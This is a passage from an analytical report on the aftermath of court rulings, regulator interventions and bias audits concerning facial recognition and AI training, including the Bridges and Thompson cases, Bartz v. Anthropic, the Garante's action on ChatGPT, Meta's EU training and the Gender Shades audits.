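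The judges' view of their role narrowed the case further. They refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover and how well the technology works, since neither would settle whether the policy was lawful. Page notes that they also dismissed questions about permanent cameras as "speculation". They accepted, Page adds, that the Met might have used one watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a matter of how officers applied the policy. In Ball (2026), *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, calls this approach "defensible" as strict public law but wonders where campaigners can take their wider concerns. Wynne saw similar narrowing at the Windscale inquiry, though here the claimants did part of it themselves.

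Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, drew a broader conclusion from the ruling. *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*, a press report, quotes him as saying that the question is no longer whether to use the technology but "why we would choose not to". He added that the government should enable such tools and not over-regulate them. The judges had expressly declined to consider the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues make a similar point about the headlines in *Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, noting that the judges decided only the legal issues Thompson had put to them.

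Rowley's remark illustrates a shift in the burden of proof. Anyone who argues that the Met's rules are too vague must now explain why the High Court was wrong. Legally, the shift is smaller than the remark suggests, because the ruling covers one force's policy. A future claimant could still challenge a particular deployment, a permanent camera network, the technology's proportionality or its effect on ethnic minorities.

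Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether he has permission.

### How much has use grown?

No single series covers the whole period, and the available figures mix one force with many.

| Period | Area | Deployments | Faces scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | South Wales | About 50 | About 500,000 |
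| 2023 | England and Wales | At least 63 | Less than half the 2024 figure |
| 2024 | England and Wales | At least 256 | Nearly 4.7 million |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | London | No figure here | Over 3 million |
| 2025 | London | No figure here | 4.2 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a May 2025 investigation by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit. The 2025 figure comes from Big Brother Watch. The Metropolitan Police reported the figure for the year to September 2025 in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), along with 962 arrests, about one for every 3,000 faces. Commuters may pass the same camera many times, so one person can account for several of the faces counted.

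The number of vans is also rising. The government announced ten new ones in August 2025 and said in January 2026 that it would provide 50. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described an £11 million investment to triple the number, presumably counting from a different base.

The police have also found new ways to use the technology. In Croydon, in south London, the Met mounted cameras on street furniture for a pilot from October 2025 to March 2026. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that over 470,000 people passed the cameras and officers made 173 arrests, and that similar cameras were planned for the West End and Soho. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), citing local press reports, noted that by October the Met planned to have permanent cameras on Oxford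 Street in December. In November the Met began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that can identify a person on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026) responded that the government's promises of regulation "increasingly ring hollow".

The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes a Home Office policy of October 2026 that lets immigration officials use live facial recognition for administrative breaches of immigration law as well as crimes. The policy requires specific justification and restricted watchlists, and bars officials from acting on an automated alert alone. Neither *Bridges* nor the Thompson case examined a use of this kind, so neither gives much reason to trust it.

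This deployment shows most of the signs of entrenchment rather than repair. Police scan more faces, new groups of people are subject to scanning, and a court has approved the largest user's rules.

It is unclear whether the 2020 defeat helped cause the wider rollout of facial recognition. The judges in *Bridges* recorded that both sides wanted early guidance on the technology "before it is rolled out nationally". The Home Office had helped pay for the South Wales trials, and the Met had announced regular use in January 2020, seven months before the ruling. A wide rollout was clearly likely unless the judges banned the technology.

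Police can also search the national database of custody photographs using a picture of a suspect, such as one from a doorbell camera. *Bridges* did not concern this practice, so it offers a rough comparison with live facial recognition. The Guardian and Liberty Investigates found that these searches rose from about 139,000 in 2023 to about 253,000 in 2024, an increase of over 80%, while the number of faces that live cameras scanned slightly more than doubled. If a court defeat strongly stimulated use, the gap would probably be bigger. This is weak evidence, because the two practices differ in many ways and one year is a short period, but it suggests that demand for the technology explains much of the growth.

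Better software probably explains some of it. Of the 290 South Wales alerts that the officer reviewed, 208 were wrong. The Met reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, which it expresses as 0.0003% of faces scanned. That is a flattering measure, but given the 962 arrests, even the share of alerts that were false can't be much more than 1%. The supplier told the court in *Bridges* that it typically released an improved version every year, so accuracy would probably have risen without any lawsuit.

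The ruling seems to have affected the terms of the expansion more than its size. It helped produce national guidance and testing, and may have delayed the return of live cameras in South Wales. It also gave the police a list of problems to fix, and a court has since accepted one large force's response to the main ones. If the police had won outright in 2020, they might have expanded sooner with looser rules, and a later court might then have faced worse facts. Zalnieriute warned early on that the judgment would legitimize an expansion of surveillance. Surveillance did expand, but it is hard to confirm that the judgment was the cause.

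### The plan for a statute

On November 4, 2026, the government announced that it would put police facial recognition on a statutory basis. In its response to a public consultation, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it promised "specific powers and obligations" for the bodies it authorizes to use the technology and a framework "supporting adoption" of new surveillance tools. It also promised an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

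This plan is arguably the last step in entrenchment. The Met currently relies on a policy that it wrote and could withdraw. An act of Parliament would be much harder to reverse and would remove the argument that the police lack explicit authority. It would also cover future technologies, so forces might adopt new tools without a public debate about each one.

But the plan would also impose controls that no court has imposed. The judges in *Bridges* noted that the existing camera commissioner has no enforcement powers. The new body could, in extreme cases, take action that leads to a court injunction against a police force's use of the technology. The law would also require rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. Many critics have wanted a statute for years. Big Brother Watch called it "encouraging" that Parliament would consider one, but objected that the government was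 expanding the technology at the same time. The group wants police forces to stop new deployments until the law is in place.

Much depends on the wording of the act, which nobody has published yet. The Home Office says that police will use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. In central London a wanted person could be present almost anywhere, so this test would restrict very little. The judges in *Bridges* gave a stricter rule as an example of a proper limit, under which officers must have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist *will* be present. If the act adopted that rule, the police might have to give up many deployments at crime hotspots.

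William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, raised related doubts in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Webster welcomed the plan and its compliance powers, but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, which safeguards would be in the act itself and which in a code of practice, and whether the new body would have enough money. In mid-November the government had yet to present the Police Reform Bill to Parliament.

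The plan looks more likely to entrench the technology than to shrink its use, because every part of it assumes that police will go on using facial recognition. It could still make that use considerably fairer, since a watchdog that can go to court is more useful to someone like Thompson than a policy that officers enforce on themselves.

### A developer's case: *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Courts can also divide a single AI practice into a lawful and an unlawful part. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued it for copyright infringement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in northern California ruled on whether the fair use exception in American copyright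 law covered what the company had done.

Alsup ruled separately on training and on how the company acquired the books. He held that training a language model on books was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", and that scanning books the company had bought was also fair use. Downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use, even if the company later used some of them for training. The piracy claims were to go to trial.

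Alsup then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face at trial. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is willful. With roughly 480,000 works in the class, the possible total ran from about $360 million to about $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 a work, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered only past conduct and didn't require the company to withdraw or retrain its models.

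This defeat cost far more than the one in South Wales, where the police paid Bridges no damages. But Claude stayed on the market, and the court ruled that the company's central activity was lawful. As with facial recognition, the court objected to how the organization had carried out the activity rather than to the activity itself.

Other developers mostly learned where to get books. For what Anthropic paid per pirated work, a developer could buy and scan 150 secondhand books if each cost $20. Companies that had collected their data legally could cite the ruling in their favor. Those that hadn't, and the people who might sue them, now knew roughly how much it might cost. That September, authors sued Apple over its alleged use of pirated books, and record companies amended their case against the music generator company Suno to allege that it had illegally copied songs from YouTube.

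Other courts may not follow the half of *Bartz* that favored the developer. A district judge's decision doesn't bind them, and because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed it. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful, because models can flood the market with competing works, and said the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

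The case also does not show that criticism helped Anthropic more than an outright win would have. If the company had bought all its books from the start, it could have obtained the same ruling on training and kept the $1.5 billion. The authors got money and an end to one way of acquiring books, but no control over training.

### How often is a court win hollow?

Both cases might suggest that winning in court achieves little. Lawyers have long had this worry about judicial review, in which a judge usually decides whether an authority reached its decision lawfully and, if it didn't, lets it decide again. The authority can then correct the procedure and reach the same result. Three studies, none of them about AI, have tried to measure what happens next.

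*The Value and Effects of Judicial Review* (Bondy, Platt and Sunkin, 2015) examined 502 judgments that the Administrative Court in England issued over 20 months between 2010 and 2012, and asked lawyers who had worked on the cases what happened afterward. About 80% of successful claims brought the claimant some tangible benefit, such as a service or a favorable new decision. The lawyers who replied may have remembered their better results, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

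In *Judicial Review Outcomes* (2004), Creyke and McMillan looked at Australian cases in which a court had set aside a federal agency's decision and sent it back. They asked the agencies what happened next, and the agencies had less reason to exaggerate the applicants' success. About 60% of the applicants eventually got a favorable outcome.

*To the Chevron Station* (Schuck and Elliott, 1990) examines more than 2,000 federal appeals court decisions on American agencies. When a court sent a case back to the agency, the challengers obtained major changes about 40% of the time.

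These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the English figure includes any tangible benefit while the American one includes only major changes, and many of the American cases concerned regulations that affect whole industries. They therefore don't show that English courts are twice as effective. But all three results are evidence against the view that winning usually brings the challenger no practical benefit. Even at the lowest rate, challengers often got a substantially different result from an agency that could have tried to justify its first one.

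In Australia, about 40% of applicants who won in court still did not get a favorable outcome. Many of them presumably received the same decision again with better reasons, which would have made it harder to challenge. This is the South Wales pattern on a small scale, and it seems to be common, though not the norm.

These studies are hard to apply to AI mainly because they mostly track what claimants got, not what happened to the practice they complained about. Suppose a housing office's fraud software wrongly flags a tenant, who sues, wins and gets her benefits back with arrears. Her case would count as a success with a tangible benefit. The office might then rewrite its notices and double the number of claims it scores, but the study would not record either change. A study could therefore find a high rate of real benefits for claimants even if many of the deployments they challenged became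 entrenched.

Studies that start from judgments can miss much of what litigation achieves. A study of successful claims would leave out Thompson because he lost, although he received a settlement and the Met narrowed its watchlists after he sued.

To test for entrenchment directly, researchers would need to track the scale of successfully challenged policies for several years and compare them with similar policies that courts upheld or nobody challenged. A person who wins a case against an AI deployment can reasonably expect some real benefit, but until someone does this research, there is no comparable figure for whether the deployment will shrink.

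## What happens after a privacy regulator objects to an AI product?

Privacy regulators often help decide how a company should fix its product, whereas the British judges in the facial recognition cases identified the faults and left the police to work out the fixes. Regulators can intervene before a product launches, or soon afterward, and send the company a list of changes that would satisfy them.

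In Europe, privacy regulators enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a company process personal data only if it has a legal basis. When the purpose is training AI models, the argument is mostly about two bases, consent and "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest means that the company needs the data for a lawful purpose that people's rights don't outweigh, and it lets the company use the data of everyone who doesn't object. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects that many users would never consent and most would never object, so the choice of basis largely decides how much data the company gets.

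### ChatGPT in Italy

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and soon had wider concerns, which it later set out in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It suspected that OpenAI hadn't told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training on it, gave out false information about people, and didn't check users' ages although the service was meant for people over 13. On March 30 the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked access there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

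The Garante and OpenAI met by video on April 5. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set OpenAI nine conditions. The ban would stop applying once OpenAI had met the first seven, which were due by April 30.

| Condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain publicly how training uses personal data | Published an explanation in its privacy policy and help center |
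| 2. Let people object to training on their data, even if they don't use ChatGPT | Added a form for Europeans |
| 3. Let people correct false output about themselves, or erase their data if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the notice before sign-up | Put links on the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
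| 6. Let users object to training on their own chats | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask every user's age | Asked new users for a birth date and existing users for a declaration |
| 8. Plan proper age verification, to start by September 30 | Said in September that it would use Yoti, an outside company |
| 9. Run a media campaign, with content agreed with the Garante, by May 15 | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers, without agreeing the content first |

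OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28 and told the Associated Press that it had "addressed or clarified the issues" (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). The same day, ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* carried the Garante's statement describing the improvements.

None of the conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain its existing models, or restricted what people could use ChatGPT for. The most serious objection was probably the missing legal basis, since without one the training was unlawful. OpenAI could meet that condition by choosing a different basis and editing its documents, and the Garante left open whether the choice was valid. False statements about real people were much harder to fix, because they come from the way the model generates text. OpenAI had no method for correcting them when the service resumed.

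The investigation continued for another 18 months. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the data breach, training without an adequate legal basis, giving people too little information, not verifying ages and mishandling the media campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the court relied on the EU's one-stop shop rule, under which a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it is based. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. It set up an Irish company four days after the bug, and in February 2024 the Irish regulator recognized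 that company as OpenAI's European base. The court held that every unfinished case should then have moved to Ireland.

The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then. The judge replied that this would require a court to examine the violations before deciding which authority had jurisdiction over them. Other national regulators had already sent their files to Ireland.

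Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) presented the result as a victory for the law firm's client. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, called a company's choice of European base a "strategic lever" for managing risk, but stressed that the alleged violations remain open and will presumably go to the Irish regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) noted in March that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

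OpenAI therefore ended up with neither a European finding against the launch nor a ruling in its favor. The Italian changes let it return to the country and gave it a record of cooperation, but they probably contributed little to ChatGPT's growth, since the product also spread quickly in countries that never blocked it. This looks more like repair than entrenchment, and the penalty failed for separate reasons.

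### Meta and the Irish regulator

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its European base in Ireland, so it answers mainly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). In March 2024 it consulted the DPC about its plan to train its language model on public posts by adults in the EU, and in June it announced that training would start on June 26. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. The DPC had concerns too, and Meta paused the plan.

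In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on training AI models with personal data. The board responded in December with general criteria and left several questions for national regulators to decide case by case (Malwarebytes, 2025). But when Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that training would go ahead, it wrote that the opinion "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". Fortune (2025) relayed this interpretation. General criteria can't approve a particular plan, however, and Meta later revised its plan at the DPC's request.

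On May 21, 2025, the DPC (2025) listed the changes Meta had made. Users got clearer notices, more time and an easier objection form that worked inside the apps. Meta also improved its filters and its methods for stripping identifying details from the data, and updated its risk assessments. Meta had to report by October on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC didn't say the training was lawful, but Agence Europe, a news service, reported the statement as approval.

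The Cross-Border Data Forum article concludes that Meta resumed under conditions that "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". That seems to overstate the change. Meta still planned to use adults' public posts without asking for consent, and users who didn't want this still had to object. By April 2025, Meta had also added people's conversations with its AI assistant to the announced plan.

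### How far did the Cologne court rely on the regulator?

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organization, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on May 12, 2025, to stop Meta's training before it began. The DPC issued its statement the day before the hearing. The court refused the injunction on May 23, and Meta started training on May 27, the day the judges published their reasons.

In the full judgment, available from Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the judges did their own substantive analysis. They asked whether Meta had a legitimate interest, whether it needed the data, and whether people's rights outweighed that interest. Because these were emergency proceedings, Meta only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not. Whether people's rights outweighed Meta's interest depended on whose data it was and where it appeared.

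| Data | Can the person keep it out? | Why the court allowed training |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own posts since June 26, 2024 | Yes, by objecting or making posts private | Users had to expect it after Meta's announcement |
| A user's own older posts | Yes, in the same ways | Users couldn't have expected it, but could prevent it |
| Information about someone in another person's account | No, only the account holder can object | Little risk to the individual after Meta's safeguards |
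| Sensitive information about someone in another person's account | Only by asking for its removal | The GDPR's ban on using it applies once the person asks |

The June 2024 date comes from the plan that Meta had paused. The judges reasoned that the announcement of that plan had made Meta's general intention clear, even though Meta later withdrew it. This made it easier for Meta to use posts from the months when regulators were holding up the training. The Hamburg data protection regulator, which gave evidence as Meta's local supervisor, would have preferred to count from May 27, 2025.

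The regulators' work also mattered elsewhere in the judgment. The judges saw no reason to depart from safeguards that, in their account, the European board had developed over several months with Meta's project in mind. This seems to give the board too much credit, because it had issued general criteria and the DPC had made the recommendations to Meta. The judges also noted that their view matched that of the DPC, which had "so far" not banned the training and wanted to watch its effects first, so the DPC's decision to wait counted in Meta's favor.

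In *AI hot mess*, Pesch (2025), a law professor, objects that the court gave undue weight to a one-page statement that cites no provision of the GDPR. Two people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges had said they would probably have to follow the DPC. They also said the decision reversed views the judges had expressed in the courtroom. One of them was on the plaintiff's side, though Pesch found their accounts consistent.

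The judgment would be much weaker without the safeguards that came out of the DPC's engagement, although its reasoning doesn't formally depend on the DPC's statement. The objection form is especially important, because most of the court's argument about older posts relies on it. The judges didn't test the form. They accepted Meta's declaration that it worked, apart from normal error rates, despite the consumer organization's reports of individual failures.

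The court's judgment on Meta's AI training mostly cites the Hamburg regulator as agreeing with the court, for example that training was necessary in principle. But Taylor Wessing, which had an observer at the hearing, reported that the regulator questioned whether Meta needed such large amounts of data. The regulator had planned to halt the training in Germany for at least three months, but dropped the plan within days of the ruling, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

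Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*. Law firms were more enthusiastic. In a second article, Taylor Wessing (2025) recommended the court's reasons as a reference for any company wanting to train AI on customer data, and Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) said they offered a "clear roadmap". Such advice can extend a ruling's influence well beyond what the judges decided. The Cologne judges had made only a summary assessment, and they left a full trial to consider whether to ask the EU's highest court about other people's sensitive data.

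A different result at a full trial might come too late to help much, since the judges acknowledged that data is hard to remove from a model after training. In August 2025 another German court dismissed a Dutch foundation's application against the training because the matter was no longer urgent enough.

This is a fairly strong case of entrenchment. Training went ahead across the EU, a court provisionally approved it, and the next challenger has to explain why safeguards that satisfied a regulator and a court aren't enough. But Meta also lost almost a year, and it might have won in Cologne with its 2024 plan. The court's reasons suggest that winning would have been harder then, because the 2024 plan gave users only two weeks' notice and a form that Pesch describes as hidden deep in Meta's settings.

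### Did LinkedIn follow the same path?

LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it would start training its own models on European members' data in early November. The DPC again raised concerns before launch. LinkedIn improved its notices and risk assessments, kept its opt-out, and agreed to report on its safeguards within five months of starting. No public pause or referral to the European board was necessary this time, perhaps because both sides had learned from the Meta case what the DPC would accept.

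LinkedIn reduced the types of data it would use and how far back the data went, and it filtered out some sensitive material, such as posts about trade unions. These changes modestly limited the training itself. The DPC's statement on Meta doesn't mention any similar limits.

The DPC (2025) also wrote that it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's training, though it saw no need to intervene further for now. Its earlier statement on Meta had contained no such sentence. The DPC may have added it because of how others had used the Meta statement, but it gave no reason.

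### Bunnings and facial recognition in Australian shops

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, ran facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to deal with repeat offenders. The cameras captured the face of everyone who walked in. Australian law normally requires consent for collecting this kind of data.

In November 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled that Bunnings had breached the privacy of "likely hundreds of thousands" of people by using facial recognition. Vladimirova lists five main findings in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. Three were problems a shop can fix: signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, and the company had no clear policy on handling the data. The other two, that customers hadn't consented and that scanning everyone was out of proportion to the problem, are harder to fix because a shop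 can't ask a suspected thief for permission and has to scan every face to find the few it wants.

Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to review the ruling, and in early 2026 the tribunal reversed its most important finding. The tribunal decided that Bunnings could rely on exceptions to the consent rule for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting people in its stores. It accepted the commissioner's test for collecting faces without consent, which is based on whether the technology suits the problem, whether less intrusive methods exist, and whether its use is proportionate. But it reached a different conclusion after hearing from staff about assaults, weapons and death threats. The tribunal still agreed that Bunnings had given customers too little notice and should have done a formal, documented risk assessment.

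As in *Bridges*, a company could address the surviving findings with better paperwork and signs. By contrast, the American order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid barred it from using facial recognition for years.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which includes the Privacy Commissioner, emphasized the points it had won. In its first response, it welcomed the tribunal's view that even a momentary scan counts as collecting data. It then revised its guidance for retailers. The OAIC maintains that the ruling confirmed "a high bar" for facial recognition, that retailers must assess each use separately, and that the law demands a precautionary approach. But the new guidance also explains how retailers should apply the exceptions to consent, which means the OAIC is advising companies on how to lawfully carry out a practice it had earlier found unlawful.

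Vladimirova, who teaches law at Monash University, expects much wider use. In Vladimirova's view, an organization can now justify scanning people without consent with a story about risk, backed by statements from its own staff, and workplaces and schools could do the same. The tribunal's test is stricter than that, since it also covers alternatives and proportionality. Still, many large shops could probably produce similar testimony about violent customers, so the test may be easier to meet in practice than the OAIC hopes.

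Little is known so far about what other retailers have done. The commissioner ruled against the department store chain Kmart in August 2025, and the tribunal will hear that case in early 2027. If Kmart also wins on consent, Vladimirova's prediction will look much stronger, but if it loses, retailers will have an example of a use that fails the test.

Bunnings also differs from the other cases because its trial had ended three years before the commissioner ruled, so the tribunal strengthened the practice's legal basis without any increase in its use. The causal link is unusually clear, however, because the tribunal would have had nothing to review without the commissioner's adverse finding.

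### What users gained

Defenders of this style of regulation can point to concrete changes. The Cross-Border Data Forum article credits the Garante with forcing OpenAI to add a privacy notice, a training opt-out and age checks within weeks. It also credits the wider European investigations with pushing AI companies to set up European offices and publish European privacy policies. It argues that none of that "would have happened on a voluntary basis".

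How companies behave when nobody intervenes lends some support to this. Meta wrote in April 2025 that it had been training on similar data in other regions since it launched its models, and that Google and OpenAI had already used Europeans' data. Pesch, although very critical of Meta, concedes that its users got more say than its rivals' users did. Many people on X learned from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default. If Meta would otherwise have launched with little notice to users, the DPC's negotiations left Europeans better off.

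The poor record of fines also makes negotiation look better. By noyb's count, companies had paid only 0.6% of the DPC's fines by September 2025, with billions of euros still under appeal. The Garante's fine against OpenAI came to nothing, but by spring 2023 the company had made most of the changes the Garante ordered.

The right to object mostly protects people who hear about it and act in time. In April 2025 the Icelandic authorities published a notice, *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans' personal data* (Ísland.is, 2025), telling people who wanted to object that they "must act quickly". Someone who appears in a friend's public photo can't object to its use at all, and neither can a parent whose child's school posts class pictures. An objection also affects only future training. Neither Meta's announcement nor the DPC's statement gives the number of people who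 used the right, which one would need to judge its value.

Regulators have sometimes obtained more than notices and forms. The DPC took X to court in August 2024 over Grok, and X permanently stopped training on the European posts at issue. The Garante has kept the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek out of Italy, which the Cross-Border Data Forum article attributes to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. These cases suggest that a company's willingness to negotiate strongly affects whether its product survives an objection. They also weaken the excuse that regulators could not have obtained more.

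Regulators may soon lose the power to decide whether AI training requires consent. In November 2025, PPC Land reports, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to clarify that AI training can count as a legitimate interest, partly because national regulators had handled the issue inconsistently. If the proposal becomes law, it will give companies a firmer legal basis than the DPC or the Cologne court provided, and opponents who want an opt-in system will have to persuade legislators to reverse it.

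## What happens after an audit finds a system biased or inaccurate?

Unlike most court judgments and regulators' letters, audits of error rates include a measurement that anyone can repeat after a repair to see whether the rates changed. Facial analysis software has one of the best-known records of repeat audits. British police forces have also used laboratory tests to decide whether to keep using facial recognition, and at which settings.

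### Gender Shades and its repeat

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as men or women: Microsoft's, IBM's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. The usual collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

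Overall, the products were right for 88% to 94% of the faces. But *Gender Shades* also divided the faces into four groups by skin type and gender, and all three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and included many people of both skin types, and found the same pattern. Every mistake Microsoft's product made on the South African portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

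The companies received the audit results in December 2017 and were named publicly in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the companies' systems and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, 2018 | Errors on lighter men, 2017 | Errors on lighter men, 2018 |
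|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

The three companies that the first audit named had improved a lot, while Amazon and Kairos performed about as badly as the others had a year earlier. This suggests that naming companies led them to improve, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions.

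IBM also published its own version of the test, in which IBM's error rate for darker women was 3.5% rather than 17%. It had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Amazon made a similar argument about confidence settings when the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's product on members of Congress.

Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from recognizing who they are. The American standards agency NIST later tested 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching of photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A company could therefore fix the fault that Gender Shades found without making a police system any fairer.

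The repeat audit is good evidence of repair but provides little evidence about entrenchment, because it didn't measure how widely customers used the products afterward. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in 2019, and in 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all stopped or paused sales to the police, so deployment doesn't seem to have simply expanded.

### What a passed audit can't show

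Some American legislators wanted to use the results of such audits to decide whether facial recognition should be accredited or suspended. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues argued against treating audits as certificates of safety, although several of them had run the best-known audits. To show why, they made a new test from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 in each of the four groups, and used it in October 2019 on products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Earlier audits hadn't covered Clarifai.

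The gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups on gender was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. On age, the gap was about 29 points for Microsoft and Amazon, and 11 for Clarifai. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly closed the gap on the task for which auditors had publicly criticized them, but did badly on a task those audits hadn't covered. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only what auditors test. The age result is weaker evidence than the gender result, because the celebrities' ages differed between groups. The lighter women, for example, were on average nine years younger than the darker men.

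They conclude from this that failing an audit can be a reason to halt a system, but passing one can't, by itself, be a reason to deploy it. Passing is only a minimum, or "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". Every test covers particular tasks, groups, photographs and settings. A serious failure within that range is enough to show that the system can harm somebody, but a good result doesn't show how the system performs outside it, whether the company collected its training data properly, or whether anyone should be using the system for this purpose at all.

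The argument seems right, but the words "by itself" matter, because a police force that has passed several tests, written clear rules and monitored its results has more than a passed audit to rely on. Failed tests need interpretation too, because a fault at one setting may disappear at another, and a system that works well can fail a small test by chance.

It is also hard to maintain in public debate that failing an audit is a reason to suspend a system but passing one is not a reason to use it. If a city suspends facial recognition because the software is biased, and a new version then passes the same test, the city has lost its stated reason for the suspension. Officials who had other objections, such as the effect on protest, would have to start a new argument. This is one fairly direct way a critical audit can end up supporting a deployment.

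### Does better accuracy help the people being watched?

Some critics think that fixing the bias can make matters worse. Suppose the police put cameras in a neighborhood where many Black people live and use a watchlist of people they have arrested. If the software is bad at recognizing Black faces, it misses many of the Black people on the list, and after the fix it catches more of them. If the police arrested Black people for offenses they tended to overlook in White people, the watchlist would reflect that imbalance, and more accurate software would enforce it more thoroughly.

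Raji and colleagues warn that auditing a harmful task may make it seem normal. Their example is gender classification, which can harm transgender people whether or not the software guesses correctly. Big Brother Watch objects to bias in live facial recognition, but it also says that its use for general surveillance "has no place in a democracy like Britain", an objection that improving accuracy would not resolve.

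The usual reply is that errors hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Officers stopped Shaun Thompson because the facial recognition system misidentified him as his brother. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. Fewer false matches would mean fewer such cases, whatever one thinks of the watchlist.

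Both sides can be right because they are talking about different errors. False alerts affect people who aren't on the watchlist, so reducing them helps almost everybody who walks past. Missed matches affect people who are on it. Raising the hit rate, the share of watchlisted people the software recognizes, helps the police and missing people whose families want them found, but it exposes everyone else on the list to more enforcement. A single "accuracy" figure combines the two errors, but an auditor who reports them separately can ask for fewer false alerts without also recommending that the police catch more people.

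### South Wales and the borrowed threshold

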